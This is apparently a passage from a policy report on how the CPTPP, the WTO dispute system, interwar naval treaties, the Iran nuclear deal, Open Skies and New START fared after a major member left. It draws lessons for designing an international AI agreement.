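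Members meeting in Hanoi also agreed to negotiate updates to the rules on services and electronic commerce, and to set up a platform for cooperation against economic coercion, according to Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026). They will open a temporary support office in Japan. The agreement had operated for almost eight years without a support office, with a different member chairing it each year, so it had never depended on American money or staff.

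The Pacific trade pact is much smaller without the United States. Global Affairs Canada's *Minister Sidhu to strengthen Canada's trade partnerships at CPTPP Commission Meeting* (2026) puts its share of world GDP at 14 per cent, even with Britain included. Brookings' *The high stakes of TPP ratification* cited economists who estimated that the original pact would raise annual world income by about $492 billion by 2030. The same economists later put the gain from the eleven-member version at about $147 billion, less than a third as much.

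Both figures come from models, and measuring the agreement's actual effect is harder. Canada's goods exports to the other members reached $36 billion in 2025, over 17 per cent more than in 2021, which the Canadian government presents as proof that the agreement is working. But prices also rose over those years, and trade was still recovering from the pandemic in 2021. The agreement took effect for Canada in 2018, so the comparison also lacks a year without it. The export figures show that members still trade a great deal with one another, but not how much of that trade the agreement created or how much more there would have been with the United States inside.

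### How the United States disabled WTO appeals

In a WTO dispute, a panel, usually of three trade specialists, hears the complaint and writes a report. Either side can then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which is supposed to have seven members, three of whom hear each case. The WTO's member governments adopt the ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can get permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs.

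By contrast, a single objection can stop an appointment to the Appellate Body. From 2017 the United States objected to every appointment, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers, missed deadlines and treated their earlier rulings as binding precedent. Some other governments shared parts of this criticism. As terms expired, the number of judges fell below the three needed to hear a case, and the body stopped functioning on 11 December 2019. The Biden administration continued to block appointments. In September 2026 the United States, for the hundredth time, stopped the selection process from starting, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

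Without the Appellate Body, a country that loses a WTO case can block the ruling by appealing it. Under Article 16.4 of the WTO's dispute rules, governments cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and there is now nobody to hear the appeal. The report therefore never becomes binding, and the winner never gets permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". Indonesia did it in 2022 after losing a case to the European Union over its ban on nickel exports. The United States did it in 2023 after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs, and China did it the same year in a case that the United States had won.

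By vetoing appointments, the United States enabled any losing country to block the ruling against it. The United States had broken no explicit rule about appointments, and it owed no notice because it had not withdrawn. Some lawyers proposed appointing judges by majority vote, but governments were unwilling to give up consensus, which also protects each of them.

### Rebuilding appeals by arbitration

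The European Union and a group of other members used the existing rules to get around the blockade. Article 25 allows two WTO members to settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. They must notify the other members but don't need their permission. In January 2020, a few weeks after the Appellate Body stopped working, ministers announced at Davos that they would use this article to hear appeals. That March, 16 of them, including the EU's, confirmed the plan in a statement reproduced in WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*.

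The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) began on 30 April 2020 with 19 participants, including China (Zhou, *China, EU join 19-member temporary global trade dispute system*). Its members had replaced the Appellate Body among themselves in less than five months. They had no new treaty to ratify, because each government was only promising in advance to use a procedure it had already accepted.

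Under the arrangement, an appeal works as follows:

1. When two participants have a dispute, they sign an arbitration agreement in which they give up appeals to the empty Appellate Body.
2. A panel hears the case as usual and sends its final report to the two sides.
3. Before the report goes to the whole WTO membership, a side that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend its work. This stops the report from entering the ordinary adoption procedure.
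4. Three arbitrators, drawn from a standing pool of ten, review the legal points and aim to finish within 90 days.
5. Their award binds both sides. Governments do not vote on it, so no third country can block it.

Under Article 25, the WTO's ordinary procedures for compliance and retaliation then apply to the award. The participants therefore kept the WTO's means of enforcement even though they had moved the appeal out of its blocked court. They still needed some WTO support, and in 2020 the United States objected to the use of the organisation's money and staff for the arrangement. A fallback inside an institution can avoid a hostile member's veto but still be exposed to that member's objections over the budget.

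Cambodia joined in September 2026, bringing the arrangement to 62 WTO members that cover 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). That count includes the European Union and each of its 27 member states separately; counting the EU once gives 35 participants. Japan and Britain both joined after the arrangement began, Britain in 2025. Every CPTPP member except Brunei now belongs, judging by the participants listed in WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026). In March 2026 the CPTPP countries and the European Union jointly encouraged others to join, according to DFAT's *2026 CPTPP EU joint ministerial statement* (2026).

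The 60.4 per cent is probably the participants' share of all trade, including their trade with outsiders, but the arrangement works only when both sides of a dispute belong to it. If trade were spread evenly across the world, about 36 per cent of it (60.4 per cent of 60.4 per cent) would be between participants. The actual share depends on who trades with whom, but it must be lower than 60.4 per cent.

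The arrangement has decided few cases. Arbitrators gave their first award in December 2022, largely upholding a panel's finding that Colombia had broken the rules by putting duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The second award came in July 2025, after the European Union complained about Chinese court orders that barred owners of telecommunications patents from suing in other countries. The panel had mostly sided with China, but the arbitrators reversed its central finding and gave China 90 days to comply. The Chinese case is the stronger evidence that the arrangement can work, because a major power had agreed in advance to be bound and then lost on appeal.

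By then the arrangement had been running for more than five years and had produced only two awards. The low number could mean that the arrangement is working, because a country that cannot block a panel's report by appealing to a defunct body has more reason to settle or accept the report. It could also mean that participants have few serious disputes with one another. Pelc, in *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?*, studied countries' trade policies before the arrangement began and concluded that participants joined mainly to be able to bring challenges. If so, they expected to use the arrangement, or at least to be able to threaten to use it.

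### What the replacements cannot do

Neither replacement binds the United States. It has no obligations under the CPTPP, and although WTO rules still bind it, it can stop a ruling against it from taking effect. In November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel to examine new American duties on its goods, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil wins, the United States can appeal into the void. Brazil's membership of the arbitration arrangement will make no difference, because the United States is not a member. India, South Korea and Indonesia are also outside it. The arrangement has restored order among willing countries but does not constrain the United States, whose conduct caused the problem.

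A workaround may also make the original problem less urgent. Governments hardly discussed the Appellate Body at the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. They supported returning to dispute settlement reform "once the time is right", according to eTrade for all's *Ministers exchange views on key WTO topics, consider paths forward at MC14*. Lari-Williams (2026), in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, called the subject a "footnote" to the conference and argued that the arbitration arrangement is a better guide to the future of WTO disputes. The reform talks in October had four tracks, according to the WTO's summary (2026): decision-making, foundational issues, development and a level playing field. But American opposition is enough to explain the lack of progress. When Britain joined the arrangement in 2025, it saw "no immediate prospect" of a solution, according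 to IELP Blog's *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025).

The trade cases are encouraging evidence that a group can rebuild its rules quickly, but weaker evidence that members of an AI agreement would have a reason to do so. A tariff cut between Japan and Vietnam benefits both countries whether or not the United States takes part. Two countries that accept binding appeals also gain from each other's promise. The eleven remaining members of the Pacific pact lost its largest market but still benefited from the agreement.

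A limit on training frontier models might not be worth keeping after the largest member withdraws. Members with advanced AI companies would give up capability while the country that left kept training such models, and much of the danger the limit was meant to prevent would remain. Countries with no such companies would give up little by complying, but their compliance would also reduce the danger very little. Other parts of an AI agreement are more like trade agreements. If two governments exchange reports of dangerous incidents, or accept each other's safety tests so that companies need not repeat them, both benefit even when the most advanced developer is outside the agreement. The remaining members would have good reason to continue those parts, although reports from countries without the most capable models would probably miss the newest dangers.

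## Automatic clauses in the 1936 naval treaty and the Iran nuclear deal

Arms limits, like AI limits, are hard to keep when a rival ignores them, so negotiators have sometimes written the response into the agreement. The naval treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in 1936 allowed them to raise its limits if a country outside the treaty exceeded those limits. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed its members to restore United Nations sanctions without winning a vote.

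A commitment is self-executing, as the term is used here, if a defined event triggers its consequence without a new political decision. Lawyers also use the term for a treaty that courts apply without further legislation. One clause of the naval treaty met the first definition exactly and worked as planned. The other clauses left room to argue about whether the event had happened or who could act on it.

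### Japan's departure from the naval limits

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship fleets of five powers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of these ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore wider than 16 inches. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited the smaller warships of Britain, the United States and Japan.

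Article 23 of the Washington treaty allowed a single member to end the whole agreement. If any member gave notice by the end of 1934, the treaty would "terminate as regards all the Contracting Powers" two years later. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, so the limits lapsed for all five powers at the end of 1936. The London treaty of 1930 expired on the same day. The original Trans-Pacific Partnership, by contrast, would have remained in force for the other members if one left.

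Japan had only the third-largest navy, but the United States would hardly have kept limiting its Pacific fleet unless Japan limited its navy too. The five powers met in London in December 1935 to negotiate a replacement treaty, and Japan asked for fleets of equal size. The American delegate, Norman H. Davis, told the Senate that the others refused because the powers had different needs and vulnerabilities, so equal fleets would have made Japan superior (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936). Japan left the conference on 15 January 1936.

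The remaining powers then negotiated a new treaty. France and Italy also refused to continue the old ratios, so the treaty did not limit the total size of a fleet. Davis argued that Japan had denounced the Washington treaty because it was too rigid, and that a more flexible one might last longer.

### Two kinds of escalator clause

An escalator clause lets the members of an arms agreement raise its limits when an outsider exceeds or rejects them. The London treaty of 1930 had one because France and Italy had not accepted its tonnage limits. The Second London Naval Treaty, signed on 25 March 1936, had two important escalator clauses, according to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

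Article 4 of the 1936 treaty kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships and lowered the gun limit from 16 inches to 14. But the gun limit would go back to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers failed to accept the lower figure before the treaty took effect, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest. Japan refused at the end of March 1937, according to Papers Past's *NAVAL ARMAMENT PROGRAMMES*, a newspaper report from that June, and the limit rose to 16 inches. The members didn't need to negotiate this change because they had already agreed on what would trigger it, the deadline and the new limit.

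The higher limit affected members differently. The United States fitted 16-inch guns to the two battleships of its North Carolina class, whose designers had planned for that change. Britain kept 14-inch guns on its new King George V class because a redesign would have delayed badly needed ships by about 18 months.

Article 25 dealt with outsiders who built ships beyond the treaty's limits, and it was much less automatic:

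1. A country outside the treaty authorises, builds or acquires a ship that exceeds the limits.
2. A member that considers a response necessary for its national security notifies the others, stating exactly how far it wants to depart from the limits and why.
3. The members consult and try to keep the departures as small as possible.
4. Three months after the first notice, every member may depart from the limits, unless they have agreed otherwise.

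The article set no new ceiling. Like a supreme-interests clause, it let each member judge whether its security required a response, but a member could use the article without leaving the treaty.

The treaty also required each member to send the others its annual building programme in the first four months of the year. Each member had to report a ship's displacement, dimensions, speed and guns at least four months before laying its keel, and report the ship again on completion. These reports would give every member time to respond to a new design, though no inspector checked them.

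### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

Japan had stayed outside the treaty, so the exchange of plans did not cover it. By early 1938 there were persistent reports that it was building oversized battleships. On 5 February, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for its plans and said that without explicit assurances they would have to treat the reports as authentic, according to a chronology on ibiblio. Japan declined, and its naval circles explained that a country with a weaker navy needed secrecy, according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*.

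In a telegram to London on 8 March, the U.S. State Department's *500.A15A5 Construction/127* (1938), the Secretary of State privately acknowledged that there was "no completely convincing evidence" to support the use of Article 25. A later draft explanation, in the U.S. State Department's *500.A15A5 Construction/133*, justified using the article on the grounds that Japan would not provide information and the members therefore had no alternative but to accept the reports.

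Britain and the United States formally invoked the clause at the start of April. The China Mail's *BIGGER BATTLESHIPS* (1938) reported that Britain's letter mentioned only tonnage, while the American one also reserved the right to fit guns above 16 inches. France said it would keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit.

The United States had wanted no upper limit. After three months of talks, the three powers signed a protocol on 30 June 1938 that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Duff Cooper, the head of the British navy ministry, told Parliament that Britain had wanted a lower limit, but that this was "the lowest figure on which agreement could be reached", according to Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938). Britain promised to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and asked the other European powers to do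 the same.

The reports about Japan were right, but the new limit was far below what Japan was building. In November 1937 it had laid down the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns. The other powers had lost their right to Japanese data when the old treaties expired, and they did not learn the ship's true size for years.

### Preservation or managed decline

Members mostly used the clauses to manage the agreement's decline. The cap on whole fleets, the Washington treaty's main achievement, was gone before anyone used an escalator clause. Members of the 1936 treaty could build as many battleships as they could afford. When they negotiated a new limit on the size of each ship, it was closer to what the most ambitious member wanted.

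But the decline was more orderly than it would have been without the clauses. The members moved to one shared figure instead of abandoning the limit, and continued to exchange building plans. Britain also extended the arrangement through separate agreements. Germany accepted the new limit on the same day, and the Soviet Union followed on 6 July, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Anglo-Soviet Agreement of 17 July 1937* (1938). Kennedy's *500.A15A5 Construction/184* describes Britain's plan to withhold ratification of a naval agreement with Poland until Poland accepted a similar protocol. Italy, which had refused to sign in 1936, acceded to the protocol in December 1938, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

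It is hard to tell how much restraint the 45,000-ton limit added, because American battleships already had to fit through the Panama Canal. But in 1940, no longer bound by the treaty, the United States ordered five battleships of about 60,000 tons that were too wide for the canal's locks. The war explains much of that decision, and the navy later cancelled the ships.

The exchange of plans was also vulnerable to false declarations and withdrawal. Germany declared its battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons, though the ship displaced more than 41,000. In April 1939 Germany ended its naval agreements with Britain, including the exchange of information, which it said required "a relationship of open confidence" (WW2DB's *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*).

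War ended what remained of the treaty, which should have run until the end of 1942. Article 24 allowed a member at war to suspend its obligations, and if consultation failed the other members could then do the same. Britain and four other Commonwealth members suspended all of theirs in September 1939, according to US Secretary of State Hull in *500.A15A5/961a*. France did so too. The United States, still neutral, followed on 2 October, and Hull (1939), in *500.A15A5/965a*, gave the other suspensions as the reason.

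The naval powers lost little by consulting for three months, because a battleship took years to build. An AI agreement would have less time for consultation, since companies have built a frontier data centre in around four months. Finke bases a proposed notice period on that figure.

### What the Iran deal exchanged

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and open it to inspection, and the others agreed to lift sanctions.

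The main limits were on enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium-235 isotope. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent, most power reactors use 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. For 15 years Iran could not enrich above 3.67 per cent or hold more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. For ten years it could enrich with only 5,060 older centrifuges. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

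The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored Iran's compliance with the limits. Its inspectors could visit Iran's enrichment plants daily, track uranium from the mine onwards, and watch the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, a standard supplement to IAEA inspection agreements that gives inspectors access to more sites at short notice.

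In return, the UN and the European Union lifted their nuclear sanctions. The United States waived its secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for doing business with Iran. The American waivers were especially valuable to Iran because few international banks or oil companies would risk losing access to the American financial system. That made the United States the largest member of the deal, although it traded little with Iran.

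### Why no veto could stop the snapback

The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which also set out the snapback, a procedure that restores lifted sanctions unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. It worked as follows:

1. A participant that believed another was seriously failing to perform its commitments took the complaint through the deal's dispute procedure, which lasted about five weeks.
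2. If that failed, the participant notified the Security Council of "significant non-performance". This started a period of 30 days.
3. Any Council member could propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody did so within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one.
4. The Council had to vote on that resolution within the 30 days. It needed nine of the 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members.
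5. If the resolution did not pass, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time.

Normally the Council needs a resolution to impose sanctions, and any of its permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. The snapback reversed this, so that sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue Iran's relief. A Russian or Chinese veto could therefore only help to restore the sanctions. Britain, France or the United States could restore them alone by sending a notification and then vetoing the resolution. The World Trade Organization's rule for adopting dispute rulings relies on a similar reversal.

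The procedure did not require anyone to prove the complaint. It would also expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025 if nobody had used the snapback by then.

### The American exit and Iran's response

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the Iran nuclear deal. The deal was a political commitment without a withdrawal clause, so he did not have to give the other parties notice. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's enrichment limits.

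The United States reimposed secondary sanctions in August and November 2018. The European Union told its companies not to comply with them, but a company could lose far more in the United States than it could earn in Iran. The French oil company Total abandoned a large gas project, and carmakers and shipping firms also pulled out. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to well under a million the following year. The other participants had kept their sanctions lifted, but Iran was getting little of the trade it had expected.

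In January 2019, Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX, a company in Paris, to try to create a payment channel that American sanctions could not reach. A European firm buying Iranian goods would pay a European firm selling goods to Iran, and the two Iranian firms would settle the same way, so no money had to move between Europe and Iran.

The channel never handled oil, Iran's main export, and its owners limited it at first to food and medicine, which American sanctions already exempted. It completed only one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020, and closed in 2023. Its owners blamed Iran for blocking further deals. Iran objected that the channel was almost useless without oil revenue.

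Heinkelmann-Wild argues in *After Exit* that institutions are more likely to survive an American withdrawal when other actors are willing and able to lead. The European governments were willing, but they could not replace the American market or order private banks to trade with Iran. China kept buying Iranian oil, but not enough to make up for Iran's losses.

Iran waited a year before reducing its own compliance. It cited a paragraph of the deal that allowed it to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part" if sanctions returned. The European governments rejected that justification and began the dispute procedure in January 2020.

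| Date | Enrichment | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Stock passes 300 kg; level rises to 4.5% | Continues in full |
| November 2019 | Restarts at Fordow, an underground plant | Continues in full |
| January 2021 | 20% | Continues in full |
| February 2021 | 20% | Iran stops applying the Additional Protocol and withholds camera recordings |
| April 2021 | 60% | Reduced access continues |
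| June 2022 | 60% | Iran removes 27 IAEA cameras |
| September 2023 | 60% | Iran bars several experienced inspectors |
| June 2025 | About 440 kg held at 60% | Access to the main enrichment plants ends after Israeli and American attacks |
| November 2026 | Stock unaccounted for | Inspections only at the Bushehr power plant |

The inspections continued in full for almost three years after the United States left, longer than the deal's nuclear limits did. Iran had reason to keep allowing them because cooperation helped it retain European and Chinese support. The deal's extra monitoring also depended on Iran's consent and the IAEA's staff, and the American exit did not directly remove either.

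Iran's later steps had other causes besides the US exit. Iran's parliament ordered 20 per cent enrichment and reduced inspections in December 2020, days after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Iran announced 60 per cent enrichment two days after an explosion at its Natanz plant. But Iran had a large economic incentive to keep to the limits before the United States left, and most of that incentive had gone by 2021.

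### The American attempt to use the snapback in 2020

On 20 August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal, the United States notified the Security Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. US lawyers argued that Resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant and that no later resolution had removed it from the list. On this reading, the right to use the snapback came from the resolution, so the United States kept it after leaving the deal.

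Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed. They pointed out that Trump's 2018 order had described the decision as ending American participation. Opponents also cited a 1971 International Court of Justice opinion, which held that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that came with them.

The American argument had some support in the wording, because the drafters had listed the participants by name and had not provided for one of them leaving. But nobody outside the Council could settle the dispute, and the other members declined to carry out the procedure. No member proposed a resolution to continue Iran's relief. Indonesia, the Council's president, said it would take no action because the members did not agree. The UN Secretary-General also refused to proceed while the legal position was uncertain.

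The United States declared on 19 September that the sanctions were back in force. Almost no other government applied them, and President Biden withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

If the United States had used the snapback in May 2018, before leaving the deal, the other parties could not have challenged its standing as they later did. They might have disputed the complaint, because Iran was then complying, but the procedure gave them no way to reject it. Because it left first, the United States lost its claim to act through the UN, though it could still harm Iran's economy.

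### The European use of the snapback in 2025

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal. On 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the procedure expired, they notified the Council. They offered to delay the return of sanctions for up to six months if Iran allowed inspectors back, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but Iran did not meet these conditions.

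This time the Council followed the steps. South Korea, as president, proposed the resolution to keep sanctions lifted, which received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions on 19 September (Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025)). China and Russia then proposed a six-month extension, which the Council also rejected (UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025)). The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) dates the return of sanctions to 27 September, while Britain dates it to 28 September, because midnight in Greenwich was still the previous evening in New York.

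China, Iran and Russia do not accept this result. In a letter in October 2025, they argued that the three European governments had also "ceased to perform" their commitments and had not exhausted the dispute procedure. In October 2023, the European governments had kept some sanctions that the deal required them to lift. China, Iran and Russia concluded that the snapback was void and that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) sets out the two positions.

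The European claim was stronger than the American one had been. Britain, France and Germany had never announced that they were leaving, they had started the dispute procedure in 2020, and they presented the sanctions they kept as a response to Iran's breaches. Most of the Council accepted their standing. But their opponents could use a version of the argument that had defeated the United States, because the text did not specify how far a participant could fall short before it lost the right to complain. An AI agreement with an automatic clause would need to define that limit and how the clause applies to a member that has given notice but not yet left.

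### Blocked sanctions and absent inspectors

The drafters had removed the veto from the snapback, but Council members can still block enforcement of the sanctions it restored. UN sanctions need a committee to update the list of targets and a panel of experts to investigate violations. The committee decides by consensus, so China and Russia can stop it from working. In April 2026 they apparently opposed updates to the list and rejected the candidates for the panel, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). They had also held up the Council's programme for March because it included a briefing on the committee.

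Shortly before the snapback took effect, Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American research institute, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge its success by whether governments could recreate the panel. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (The National, 2026) reported that the UN sanctions committee still had no chair and no panel in September 2026. Russia's ambassador said Moscow would not allow the sanctions to return "under any circumstances". But the European Union had restored its own sanctions within days of the snapback, so the clause had an effect among governments that wanted to apply it.

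Inspections got worse after the IAEA's governing board passed a resolution in November 2025 urging Iran to cooperate. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on the inspectors' return (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began another war against Iran that included further strikes on nuclear sites (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

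The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the fighting and negotiate a new nuclear deal within 60 days. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, and the United States would end all sanctions, including UN sanctions. Fighting resumed within two weeks. Vice President JD Vance said inspectors might return almost immediately, but Iran denied within hours that it had made any new nuclear commitment, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The 60 days ended on 17 August without a deal.

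In November 2026 IAEA inspectors still had no access to the sites bombed in 2025, and Iran had not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The IAEA also has not inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the June 2025 attacks, and does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

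On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said talks could resume if the United States was serious, and called the June memorandum an "available basis" for them (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)). The snapback had allowed the remaining members to restore sanctions, but inspectors could return only if Iran let them in, and the threat of sanctions had not persuaded it to.

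## Inspections and shared data under Open Skies, New START and the nuclear test ban

Inspectors in Iran needed the Iranian government's permission. Other arms agreements have collected evidence in ways that depend less on one state, or at least give each side something in return. The Open Skies Treaty let members photograph one another from the air. New START sent American and Russian inspectors to each other's missile bases. The nuclear test ban has a worldwide network of sensors. The United States and Russia have both left Open Skies, and New START has expired. The test ban has never entered into force, but its sensors still do most of what their designers intended.

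### Flights over every member's territory

The Open Skies Treaty took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members in Europe, North America and northern Asia. Each could fly an unarmed aircraft over any part of another member's territory. The observing state gave at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrived and submitted a flight plan at least 24 hours before take-off. The observed state could restrict a flight for safety reasons but could not declare a military base off limits. The cameras could pick out details 30 centimetres across, enough to tell a tank from a truck.

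Observers from both states could travel in the same aircraft on Open Skies flights, which researchers in Hamburg stressed in a report quoted in The Moscow Times (2020). Both states kept a copy of the images, and any other member could buy one. A small country without satellites could therefore study the same pictures as the United States, and governments could discuss them openly without revealing secret intelligence.

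Members made more than 1,500 flights before the United States left. Annual quotas set how many flights each state had to accept, and members had to agree on how to divide them, so a single dispute could stop all flights. No flights took place in 2018 because Georgia and Russia could not agree, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2021). Russia had barred flights within 10 kilometres of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that it treats as independent states, and Georgia had responded by refusing Russian flights.

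The United States gave six months' notice in May 2020 and left the treaty on 22 November. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it cited the restrictions near Georgia and others over Moscow and Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. The United States lost little intelligence by leaving, because it has excellent satellites. The Moscow Times (2021) noted that most of its European allies had none. Nine European governments regretted the decision and promised to keep implementing the treaty, The Brussels Times reported.

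### How shared data can reach a former member

After the United States left Open Skies, Russia could no longer fly over it, but America's allies could still fly over Russia. Russia asked them for written guarantees that they would not pass the images to Washington. It also wanted assurances that it could keep photographing American bases in Europe. The other members declined to give separate guarantees because, they replied, the treaty already reserved the images for members.

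On 15 January 2021, less than eight weeks after the United States left, Russia announced that it would leave too. It argued that the remaining members could not guarantee that the data would not reach the United States, according to The Fulcrum, an American news site. Russia's withdrawal took effect on 18 December 2021, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

A written guarantee would not have solved Russia's problem, because most of the other members belonged to NATO, whose governments routinely share intelligence, and Russia had no way to detect a copied file. The United States could therefore have stopped opening its territory to Russian flights and still received pictures of Russia. A state that leaves an agreement can keep some of its benefits through close allies that remain members.

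This may not have been Russia's main reason for leaving. American satellites take sharper pictures than the treaty allowed, so Washington would have learned little from leaked images. President Putin also signed the withdrawal law in June 2021, a few weeks after the Biden administration said that it would not rejoin, which suggests that Russia cared more about regaining its flights over the United States. Russia probably objected mainly to being observed when it could no longer observe its chief rival, and the risk of leaks gave it a respectable argument for leaving.

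The same argument would be stronger in an AI agreement. Suppose the United States left, Britain and Japan stayed, and China kept sending the members test results and reports of dangerous incidents. Satellites cannot collect that information, so a leak would give the United States something it could not otherwise get. China would have good reason to stop reporting, even if every remaining member intended to keep its promises.

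### The 32 members that remain

The Open Skies Treaty requires its two depositaries, Canada and Hungary, to call a conference of members between 30 and 60 days after a notice of withdrawal. Members held the first conference on 6 July 2020 to consider how the treaty would work without the United States (Reif and Bugos 2020, *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions*), and the second on 20 July 2021 to discuss Russia's departure (Reif and Bugos 2021, *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws*). This clause gave the remaining members several months to plan before each exit took effect, but it could not give them a reason to continue the flights.

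The 32 remaining members pledged to continue, but they have no right to fly over the United States or Russia. Twenty-eight of them now belong to NATO, and NATO members do not use the treaty to observe one another. The other four are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine. Russia's invasion closed Ukraine's airspace in 2022. The treaty remains in force with nearly all its members, but its members have very little left to observe.

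European governments can now buy satellite images about as sharp as those Open Skies allowed. But several of the leading suppliers are American, and the US government can restrict access to their images. In March 2025 it temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been providing. A replacement for the largest member's data is less useful if that member also controls it.

### Counting warheads under New START

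New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Strategic weapons are those with the range to reach the other country. The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011. Each side checked the other's compliance through several overlapping measures.

| Measure | What each side learned | When it stopped |
|---|---|---|
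| Up to 18 inspections a year | Warheads on a chosen missile, or the state of stored and dismantled weapons | April 2020 |
| Data update every six months | Totals of missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads, with warheads listed by base | March 2023 |
| Notifications | Movements and changes in the status of individual weapons | Russia in February 2023, the United States in June |
| Telemetry exchange | Measurements broadcast by missiles during some test flights | 2023 |
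| Consultative commission, twice a year | Explanations of disputed conduct, in private | No sessions from 2022 |

By early 2021 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. That is about six notifications a day over ten years. They had exchanged more than 25,000 by the time Russia suspended the treaty, but inspections never resumed after the two sides paused them for the pandemic.

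Ten of the 18 annual inspections took place at bases with deployed missiles or bombers. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts did not know in advance which one the inspectors would choose, so a false declaration was risky. If a tenth of all missiles carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one.

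The inspections also depended on the other measures. Inspectors learned from a data update what to expect at a base, and from the notifications why the base might have changed since. Without these records, an inspector who found an extra missile could not have known whether it broke the rules.

### Russia's suspension

On 28 February 2023 Russia notified the United States that it was suspending New START. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice under a supreme-interests clause but had no provision for suspension. President Putin said Russia would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if Britain and France joined arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia still promised to stay within the numerical limits.

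The United States called the suspension legally invalid. As countermeasures, it stopped sharing its data in March and its notifications in June, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). Within about three months of the suspension, neither country was telling the other what it had deployed. The countermeasures put some pressure on Russia, which valued the American data, but Russia did not resume sharing its own.

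When Russia suspended New START, it said it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches. The suspension did not affect that commitment because it came from a separate 1988 agreement. Governments could protect AI incident reports and emergency contacts in the same way, by putting them in a separate agreement from any training limits that a government might later reject.

### What satellites could and could not replace

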